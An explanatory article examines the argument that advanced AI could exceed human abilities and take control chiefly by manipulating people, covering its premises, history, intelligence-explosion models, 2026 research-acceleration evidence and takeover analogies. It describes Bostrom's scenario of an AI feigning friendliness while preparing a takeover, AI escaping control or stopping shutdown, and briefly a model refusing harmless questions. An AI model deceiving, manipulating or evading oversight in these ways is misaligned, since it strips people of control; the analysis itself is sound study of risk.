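# Arguments that advanced AI could surpass human intelligence and manipulate people

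## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines to do things that require thought when people do them, such as reasoning, planning and using language. Since the nineteenth century, writers have warned that machines might outdo people and take control from them. In one version of this warning, an AI system gains control by influencing people, who have the hands, passwords, bank accounts and public offices that it lacks. It would not need a body or weapons, and a small number of such systems could be enough. Many AI researchers take this possibility seriously, while others consider it remote or think the idea is confused.

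The argument runs from five premises to a conclusion:

1. AI systems can come to exceed people in the abilities that matter for getting one's way, such as planning, reasoning and persuading.
2. Such ability gives power without size, strength or a body.
3. Influence can move people, partly through weaknesses in their reasoning, far enough that they lose control of events.
4. Some of these AI systems would have reason to influence people in this way.
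5. Competition leads firms and states to build and deploy such systems before anyone knows that they are safe.

Conclusion: AI systems could take control of events away from people, chiefly by influencing them, and people might be unable to get it back.

The argument needs all five premises, so it is never stronger than the weakest of them and is usually much weaker. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). At 95% each, it is about 77%. Modest disagreements about single premises can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the outcome.

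Premises 1, 2 and 3 are about capability, although premise 3 is as much about the people affected as about the AI. Premise 4 is about motive, and premise 5 is about human institutions. The separation of capability from motive comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later debate. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, includes one thesis about the means an AI would have to gain control of resources and people, and a separate thesis that cognitive ability does not determine a system's ultimate goals. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a system might try to stay switched on so that it can finish a task. A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend.

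The effect on the conclusion depends on which premise fails. If premise 1 is false and AI never gets beyond the level of a good human lobbyist, a system trying to sway a parliament would face officials, journalists and rival lobbyists as able as itself, a danger parliaments already know. If premise 2 is false, an AI might plan a better military campaign than any general and still change little, because the side with more shells wins the war. Premise 3 would fail if the technician with access to the off switch followed a written rule that no conversation, however skilful, could get them to break. The AI would then have to bypass people altogether, for instance by hacking, which is a different argument.

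If premise 4 is false, a superhuman persuader might draft speeches on request but have no goals of its own. A dictator could still misuse it, but the threat would come from the dictator. If premise 5 is false, governments might treat advanced AI as they treat new medicines, and developers would not release a system until trials had shown it to be safe. Dangerous systems would still be possible, but nobody would release them.

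### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

An IQ score is of little use for comparing a person with a machine. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that it places someone relative to other people, whereas some machines might differ from people by many orders of magnitude. Some tasks in human tests, such as memorising and calculating, are also trivial for a computer. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would fit people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. They examined more than 70 existing definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it.

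Their formal version gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The formula does make clear why breadth matters: a chess engine collects its reward in one small corner of the sum, and a system with middling skill at thousands of unrelated tasks can easily overtake it.

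The definition includes goals because, as Legg and Hutter explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an agent with no objective would show no observable sign of its intelligence. The definition does not specify which goal the agent has. A high score therefore does not settle premise 4, since a system may be excellent at reaching whatever goal its user sets without having any goal that involves manipulating people.

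*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) favours defining intelligence as success in reaching goals, on the ground that this captures what matters for control, namely that the more intelligent of two agents with incompatible goals will typically succeed. But premise 2 is then nearly true by definition, and the argument depends almost entirely on premise 1. For premise 2 to make a claim about the world, the abilities in premise 1 must be ones that a test can measure separately from success in reaching goals, such as planning or persuading, so that how much power they bring is an open question.

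Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that does most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, following a standard model in psychology. It scores two of OpenAI's frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Persuasion is not one of the ten abilities, although reasoning includes working out what other people believe.

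*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes this definition and most of its rivals on the grounds that human cognition is not itself general. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AGI already exists. "We have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", they wrote, at least "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The five premises do not depend on who is right about the label. Premise 1 requires AI to surpass people, but only in the abilities that matter for getting one's way.

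Superintelligence is a much higher bar. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains, including social skill. A score of 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues would fall well short, since it represents the abilities of one educated adult, not the combined expertise of all educated adults. An AI could also be far better than people at persuasion but worse at much else. It would then be neither an AGI nor a superintelligence, but some of the argument could still apply to it.

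### Persuasion, manipulation and related terms

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does, whether by fair or unfair means. The example of a salesman who wants a customer to buy a particular used car makes it easier to tell apart the kinds of persuasion and related concepts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study from Google DeepMind, is the source of the distinctions below.

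| Term | Meaning | What the salesman does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offering facts and reasons openly for the other person to weigh | Hands over the service record and suggests that the buyer's own mechanic inspect the car |
| Manipulation | Getting round a person's reasoning, for example through fear, guilt or false urgency | Learns that the buyer has a baby, dwells on road accidents, and talks until the buyer is too tired to compare prices |
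| Deception | Deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief | Tells the buyer that the car has never been in a crash, knowing that it has |
| Coercion | Forcibly cutting down the options a person has | Refuses to return the keys of the buyer's old car until the buyer signs |
| Nudging | Arranging a choice so that one option comes more easily, with the others still open | Prints the order form with the extended warranty already ticked |

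Rational persuasion and manipulation are both kinds of persuasion, and deception is a special case of manipulation. Coercion and nudging are separate because they change the options or how they are presented, and need not involve any argument. In practice, these categories are not always easy to tell apart. If the salesman prints the ticked box in type too small to notice, the nudge is hard to distinguish from a trick.

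Manipulation can be wrong even when it turns out well. Suppose the frightened, tired buyer drives home in a car that suits the family perfectly. Akbulut and colleagues would find a harm of process, because the salesman bypassed the buyer's judgement, but no harm of outcome. They note that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

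Fair and unfair influence are also hard to distinguish in experiments, because it is much easier to observe that people changed their minds than why. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the topic with an AI model, and then gave their final view. Those in the control condition, the comparison group that does not get the treatment, read information cards instead. The researchers called their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because participants may have responded to good reasons, manipulative cues or both. Persuasion studies commonly report such effects in percentage points, where one point is an average shift of one on a 100-point agreement scale.

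Premise 3 covers both honest and dishonest influence. A government that handed its decisions to an AI after hearing only accurate statements would have given up control just as surely as one the AI had deceived.

### A short history of the idea

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* by the young English writer Samuel Butler, under the pseudonym "Cellarius". Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more of the self-regulating power "which will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". Machines could advance by getting smaller, as the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century had in developing into watches. Butler expected the machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly rather than conquer them, because the machines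 would depend on human labour for repair and reproduction. People would serve the machines because it was in their interest to do so. Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately, and concluded that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) discussed the subject in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He thought it probable that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people would have to expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists the talk as describing a potentially rapid transition from machine intelligence to machine takeover.

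In 1965, Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could set off an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research. Good supported building one. His paper, as reproduced on the website organism.earth, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." But he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

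*Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Social manipulation would help it to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI need not begin with all six, because great skill at AI research might let it build the social skills it lacked. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI pretends to be friendly while it prepares.

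Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, brought the warning to a far larger public in 2023. He left Google that May, partly to speak freely about the risks. According to *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023), Hinton told the television programme *60 Minutes* in October that AI systems would be able to stop people from switching them off. "They will be able to manipulate people", he said, because they would have learned from every novel ever written and all the books of Machiavelli.

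On 30 May 2023, between Hinton's departure and that interview, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed.

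A second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, followed in October 2025 and goes further than the first. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Neither statement uses the word "manipulation", so a signature on either is evidence of concern about advanced AI but not of agreement with all five premises.

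O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that supporters of the 2025 text included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the chief executives of the major American AI developers but didn't expect them to sign. He thought they were stuck in a "race to the bottom", in which each competitor cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do the same.

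## Whether AI can exceed human intelligence

Machines surpassed people at arithmetic in the 1940s and at chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Premise 1 concerns broader abilities, such as research, planning and persuasion. The older arguments for it are about what is physically possible, and the recent ones are about what AI systems did in 2026.

### Physics, hardware and copying

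In a 2014 article for The Independent, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that no physical law stops particles from computing better than they do in a human brain. The brain also evolved under limits that engineers do not face, such as having to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, so it is unlikely to be the best possible thinking machine.

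Anyone who rejects this argument must hold that thought depends on something no computer can reproduce, as the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose does. But the argument shows only that better minds are physically possible, as a city on Mars is. It doesn't show whether or when people will build them.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists several advantages that machines have over brains. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 120 metres a second, and along an optical cable at close to the speed of light. A skull has room for fewer than 100 billion neurons, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. People can hold only a few items in mind at once. Programmers can also save a program, copy it exactly, or change one part and see what happens, none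 of which is possible with a brain.

The comparison of speeds is easy to misread because billions of neurons work at the same time, and a language model needs billions of calculations to produce a single word. Such models write tens or hundreds of times faster than people do, which is far less than ten million times.

The ability to copy AI models may matter more than their speed. Each human expert takes decades to train. An AI model is expensive to train, but its developer only has to train it once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Hinton has stressed that these copies can also share what they learn. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers. If a thousand copies each study different material, the developer can combine the changes to their weights so that every copy has what all of them learned. In 2023, Hinton compared this to a group of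 10,000 people in which whatever one person learns, everyone immediately knows. People have to share knowledge by talking and writing, which is slow and loses a great deal.

This describes how developers train models better than how people use them. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so what one copy learns in a conversation doesn't reach the others unless the developer later trains on the record. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories for much the same reason. Copies also share the same faults, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest, whereas ten thousand people would disagree with one another.

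### A simple model of the intelligence explosion

Even a modest lead over people could grow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Good described this intelligence explosion in 1965, and a simple model shows the conditions under which it would happen.

Let the efficiency of AI be the amount of useful thinking that a given stock of chips can do. Researchers raise it by finding better algorithms, and the easy improvements go first. Let r be the number of doublings in efficiency that one doubling of research effort buys, counting all the effort spent so far. Now suppose that AI does all of the research and that the stock of chips stays the same. Each doubling of efficiency then has two effects. The AI researchers get through twice as much work per month, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one did. Dividing the first number by the second gives the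 change in the growth rate:

2 / 2^(1/r) = 2^(1 − 1/r)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r = 2, the second requires 1.41 times the work, done at twice the speed, so it takes about 8.5 months. If r = 0.5, the second requires four times the work, also done at twice the speed, so it takes 24 months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
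| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would take only about 41 months. Nothing real can double infinitely often, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the process, and the model does not show where. With r = 0.5, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. Automating research is therefore not enough for an explosion, because r must also be above 1.

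Premise 1 can be true without an explosion. Even in the bottom row of the table, AI becomes eight times as efficient in seven years. An explosion would matter mainly because it would leave people little time to notice that AI was overtaking them and to react.

### Doubts about runaway growth

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of AI. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson doubted that one project could out-innovate everyone else combined. He argued that past innovation has mostly consisted of many small improvements, made in different places and soon sold or copied, and that a project's rivals would have AI nearly as good as its own. If Hanson is right, several firms will reach superhuman AI at around the same time. It would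 then be harder for one system to take over, since others could oppose it, but AI would still be more capable than people.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the assumption that AI's intelligence would grow rapidly. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, citing work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start.

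This figure still leaves room for an intelligence explosion. Over those roughly four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of research effort, which puts r for chips at about 5. Even if ideas become much harder to find, they can still come quickly enough to feed an explosion if the researchers are themselves improving.

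Thorstad argues more convincingly that doubling an AI's efficiency may make it only slightly better at anything its makers care about. Exponential growth in computing power has tended to bring roughly steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Intelligence has no known natural unit, so it is hard to say how many doublings separate a good researcher from a superhuman one.

AI research also requires experiments, in which researchers train models and see how they turn out. These use computing power that clever thinking cannot replace. Suppose that research depends equally on thinking and experiments, so that doubling the thinking alone raises total effort by a factor of only 1.41. With r = 2 again and a fixed stock of chips, the next doubling requires 1.41 times the work, done at 1.41 times the speed, so it takes 12 months, as does every doubling after it. The same value of r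 that produced an explosion in the table now produces steady growth. More chips would help, but factories and power stations take years to build.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Until recently there was little evidence to settle any of this. The closest thing to a direct measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), over eleven weeks METR's staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that since October 2025 scores on well-specified tasks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

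That estimate depends heavily on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, a guess that Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers cannot check that guess because Anthropic, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

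*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and AI has sped up only the algorithms, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If thinking and experiments matter equally, as in the example above, the thinking must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easy ideas are also running out sooner, which pushes the estimate towards ten. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them, so the agreement between the two estimates may be partly luck.

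The result surprised a number of forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has written extensively on AI timelines, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.)

Faster AI progress does not by itself amount to an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The evidence for the first step has become much stronger. On the second, a doubling of the pace of progress without a matching jump in computing power rules out the view that experiments limit progress from the start. Experiments could still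 become the limit later, which Davidson always thought more plausible. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", but says fully automated research would make progress two to three times faster even without one.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", measured how often its agents finished the work that researchers gave them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that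 would take four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over during those months, so some of the rise may come from people learning what to delegate.

The same report gives a mixed picture of the agents' judgement. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a major model, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

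Choosing what to try next is often described as the last part of research that will need humans. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, comparing AI models with 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate AI agent wrote the code for all of them. Each had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each task to reach the same result (a 2.3-fold advantage, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert.

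This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn fed the trend into an existing forecasting model, assuming that it would continue and that it holds for research inside the leading companies. The forecast's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But the quality of the AI models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, did not accelerate and kept doubling every 14.6 months, as it had since 2023.

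The problems in TasteVal also gave quick, clear feedback, and models do worse without it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

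### Hard problems solved, easy ones failed

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge steered the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

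The proof is much better evidence for premise 1 than the chess match was, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers letters. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, since a system can try thousands of approaches and have a computer reject the faulty ones. Mistakes get through more easily when people have to do the checking. In October, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many but not all of them in computer-checkable form. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. Someone planning a political campaign has no proof checker and may find out that the plan was bad only when it fails.

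Four days after the Riemann proof, researchers at Google published a test made up of questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions, in 136 groups of four near-identical versions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A much stricter standard required a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each. The five best models did this for 85.8% of the groups on average. Claude Opus 5.5, which had beaten the experts in TasteVal, did it for 63.0%, and would have done it for about 67% if it had not refused to answer some harmless questions.

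These results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. A single human rater got 90.8% of the questions right, fewer than the best models did on one try. Nobody gave people the sixteen-answer test. If a rater's errors are independent, someone who gets 90.8% of questions right would get four different questions right in a row only about 68% of the time. The selection of questions also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it and at least three out of four people had solved it.

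Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Such errors could keep AI out of factories, but they matter little for a system that influences people by writing to them. General unreliability is more relevant, because a plan with 50 steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time, works only about 36% of the time if nobody corrects the errors along the way. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle when the question had changed a detail, and mistakes of this kind would also spoil plans.

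### Whether "more intelligent than people" means anything

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities, mixed differently in each kind of mind, rather than a single quantity. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. On this view, calling an AI "smarter than humans" is meaningless unless one specifies which ability is being compared.

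*Humanity's First Exam* is good evidence that the mixtures differ. Across 19 types of question, models tended to do better on the types that people did worse on (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the tasks models did worst on, though people found both easy. Legg and Hutter's formula turns all of this into one number, but only because it fixes in advance how much each environment counts.

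But Kevin Kelly's conclusion doesn't follow. Athletic ability has many dimensions too, and an Olympic decathlete will still beat almost anyone at all ten events. An AI could likewise outperform people on every dimension that matters for a particular purpose, even if they can't be ranked on a single scale.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to comparing AI with unaided humans. They argue that people today can do far more than people 10,000 years ago, although their brains are much the same, because they have writing, science and machines, and that AI is one more such tool. They think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no reason to think that AI alone will be far ahead of them.

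This is a fair criticism of some of the evidence above. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, so TasteVal cannot show that Opus 5.5 is better than an expert working with Opus 5.5. A mathematician and a model produced the Riemann proof together. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

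The objection relies on two conditions that may not last. The first is that the person keeps contributing something. For some years after 1997, teams of a person and a chess program could beat the best programs, but programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little or nothing. One researcher OpenAI interviewed had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. The second condition is that the tool serves the user's interests. An official who uses one copy of an AI system to check another copy's advice is not much better protected than an official with no AI, and may be worse off because they feel safe. Many of the people an AI might try to influence will also have no comparable AI available, or will not think to ask it.

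Both objections become much weaker if premise 1 is reduced to the claim that AI can become better than people at research, planning and persuasion, without the word "intelligent". The evidence for this claim is strongest for research, where a model has already beaten individual experts on problems with clear feedback, though not at judging which problems deserve attention. The evidence is weaker for planning, since agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person half a day or more. Evidence about persuasion has to come from experiments on people.

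The narrower wording has a drawback that advocates of the argument do not always notice. If intelligence were a single quantity, a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would very likely also be a formidable negotiator, but if it is a bundle of abilities, the proof is little evidence of skill at negotiation.

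## Comparisons with small but dangerous agents

Premise 2 holds that an AI able to out-plan and out-argue people would gain power over them even without size, strength or a body. A common objection is that the AI would be only a program in a box that has no hands and that anyone can unplug. Defenders of the premise usually reply by comparing the AI to a virus, a tiger cub or the few hundred Spaniards who set out to conquer the Aztec empire. Sceptics offer other comparisons, in which the cleverer side loses.

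The forum post *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the logical form these arguments share: B leads to some result, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, so A leads to that result too. Nearly all the disagreement is about the second step. For premise 2, the similarity depends on how the small or weak party got its way. If it won by physical force or luck, the case is little help in judging a program that can only think and communicate.

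### Viruses and computer viruses

The virus that causes Covid-19 has about 30,000 letters of genetic code, which would fit in an eight-kilobyte file. It has no brain and cannot move by itself, yet it has killed more than seven million people by official counts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has compared advanced AI to an engineered virus, which gets harder to contain once it is out.

Computer viruses are a closer match to AI, since they are also software. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that disrupted much of the early internet. The ILOVEYOU virus of 2000 spread because people opened an email attachment that looked like a love letter. It then sent copies of itself to everyone in their address books, so unplugging one computer didn't remove the copies on others.

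An AI model is also a file that anyone who has it can copy, but the file is very large. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that is free to download, takes up several hundred gigabytes. Transferring that much over a home internet connection takes hours, and running the model at a useful speed requires expensive chips. ILOVEYOU ran on ordinary office computers, but there would be far fewer computers an escaped AI could run on, and their owners have a financial reason to notice what is running on them.

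Viruses also do harm by multiplying, without any intelligence. They show that a tiny thing can be dangerous, but not that ability brings power. The ILOVEYOU computer virus spread by tricking people, but its human author devised the trick. People often defeat viruses. They eradicated smallpox in the 1970s, partly because a virus cannot foresee a vaccination campaign and plan around it, as an AI with the abilities in premise 1 could.

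The essay *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out that there are mandatory reporting rules for disease, well-known bodies that receive the reports, and safety standards for laboratories. By contrast, no international law banned the development of dangerous AI systems when the essay appeared. Someone who thinks of AI as a kind of pathogen may therefore wrongly assume that similar defences exist for AI.

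### Hinton's tiger cub and his three-year-olds

Geoffrey Hinton said of AI in a 2025 interview, "We are like somebody who has this really cute tiger cub", as CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports. He said the owner should worry unless they can be very sure that the grown tiger will not want to kill them. In the same interview, he put the chance of AI taking over at 10% to 20%. Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he called this estimate a "wild guess".

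The tiger cub comparison is a good reminder that AI may not stay weak. It doesn't support premise 2, however, because a grown tiger overpowers people with teeth and muscle. The choice of animal also matters. A Great Dane puppy grows into a dog that could kill its owner, but very few do, because people spent thousands of years breeding dogs to live with them. AI developers likewise train their models to be helpful, though they have been doing it for much less time and understand the result less well. The comparison assumes that AI will turn out more like the tiger than the dog, but that depends on AI's motives, which are the subject of premise 4.

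Hinton's other comparison fits premise 2 better because it is about influence. CNN's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, by Matt Egan, reports that he warned a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that AI systems might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. In the fuller version in Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans*, an adult officially works for a playground of three-year-olds. The children are in charge, but the adult sees further ahead and can offer them something they want now, with consequences they do not foresee.

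Adults are also bigger than three-year-olds and own the candy. More importantly, small children can't protect themselves in advance. They can't agree beforehand to refuse sweets, compare which promises the adult kept, or find a second adult to check on the first. Adults routinely take such precautions. For example, many companies don't let the employee who requests a large payment also approve it, so a swindler has to fool two people. Hinton's comparison holds only if AI can get around these precautions as well as manipulate individuals.

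Hinton called a baby's control over its mother the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, though he said it was not clear to him how they could. Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN the next day that this was the wrong way to frame the issue, and that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity.

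Like babies, adults sometimes direct people cleverer than themselves, as patients do with surgeons and kings have done with ministers. But these experts are only somewhat cleverer than their employers, and they depend on them for their income or, in the case of some ministers, their lives.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), AI researcher and forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three historical cases in which a small party won partly by negotiating.

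| Commander | His own men | Opponents | Local allies | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 in the final assault | An empire of several million, with 80,000–300,000 warriors in the final battle | 80,000–200,000 warriors | Smallpox, during the war |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 | The Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec one | Some of the Inca generals | A plague, alongside a civil war |
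| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Rich port cities and the states behind them | Yes, and crucial | None that mattered |

Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and governed the capital, Tenochtitlán, through him. A Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him for leading an illegal expedition, but he defeated it and absorbed the survivors. An uprising then drove him out of the city. He found shelter with the Tlaxcalans, who were already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, and returned with a huge allied army. Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by promising that he came in peace, ambushed him, and gave orders through him for months. Afonso captured strategic ports from opponents who had more cannon than he did in several battles.

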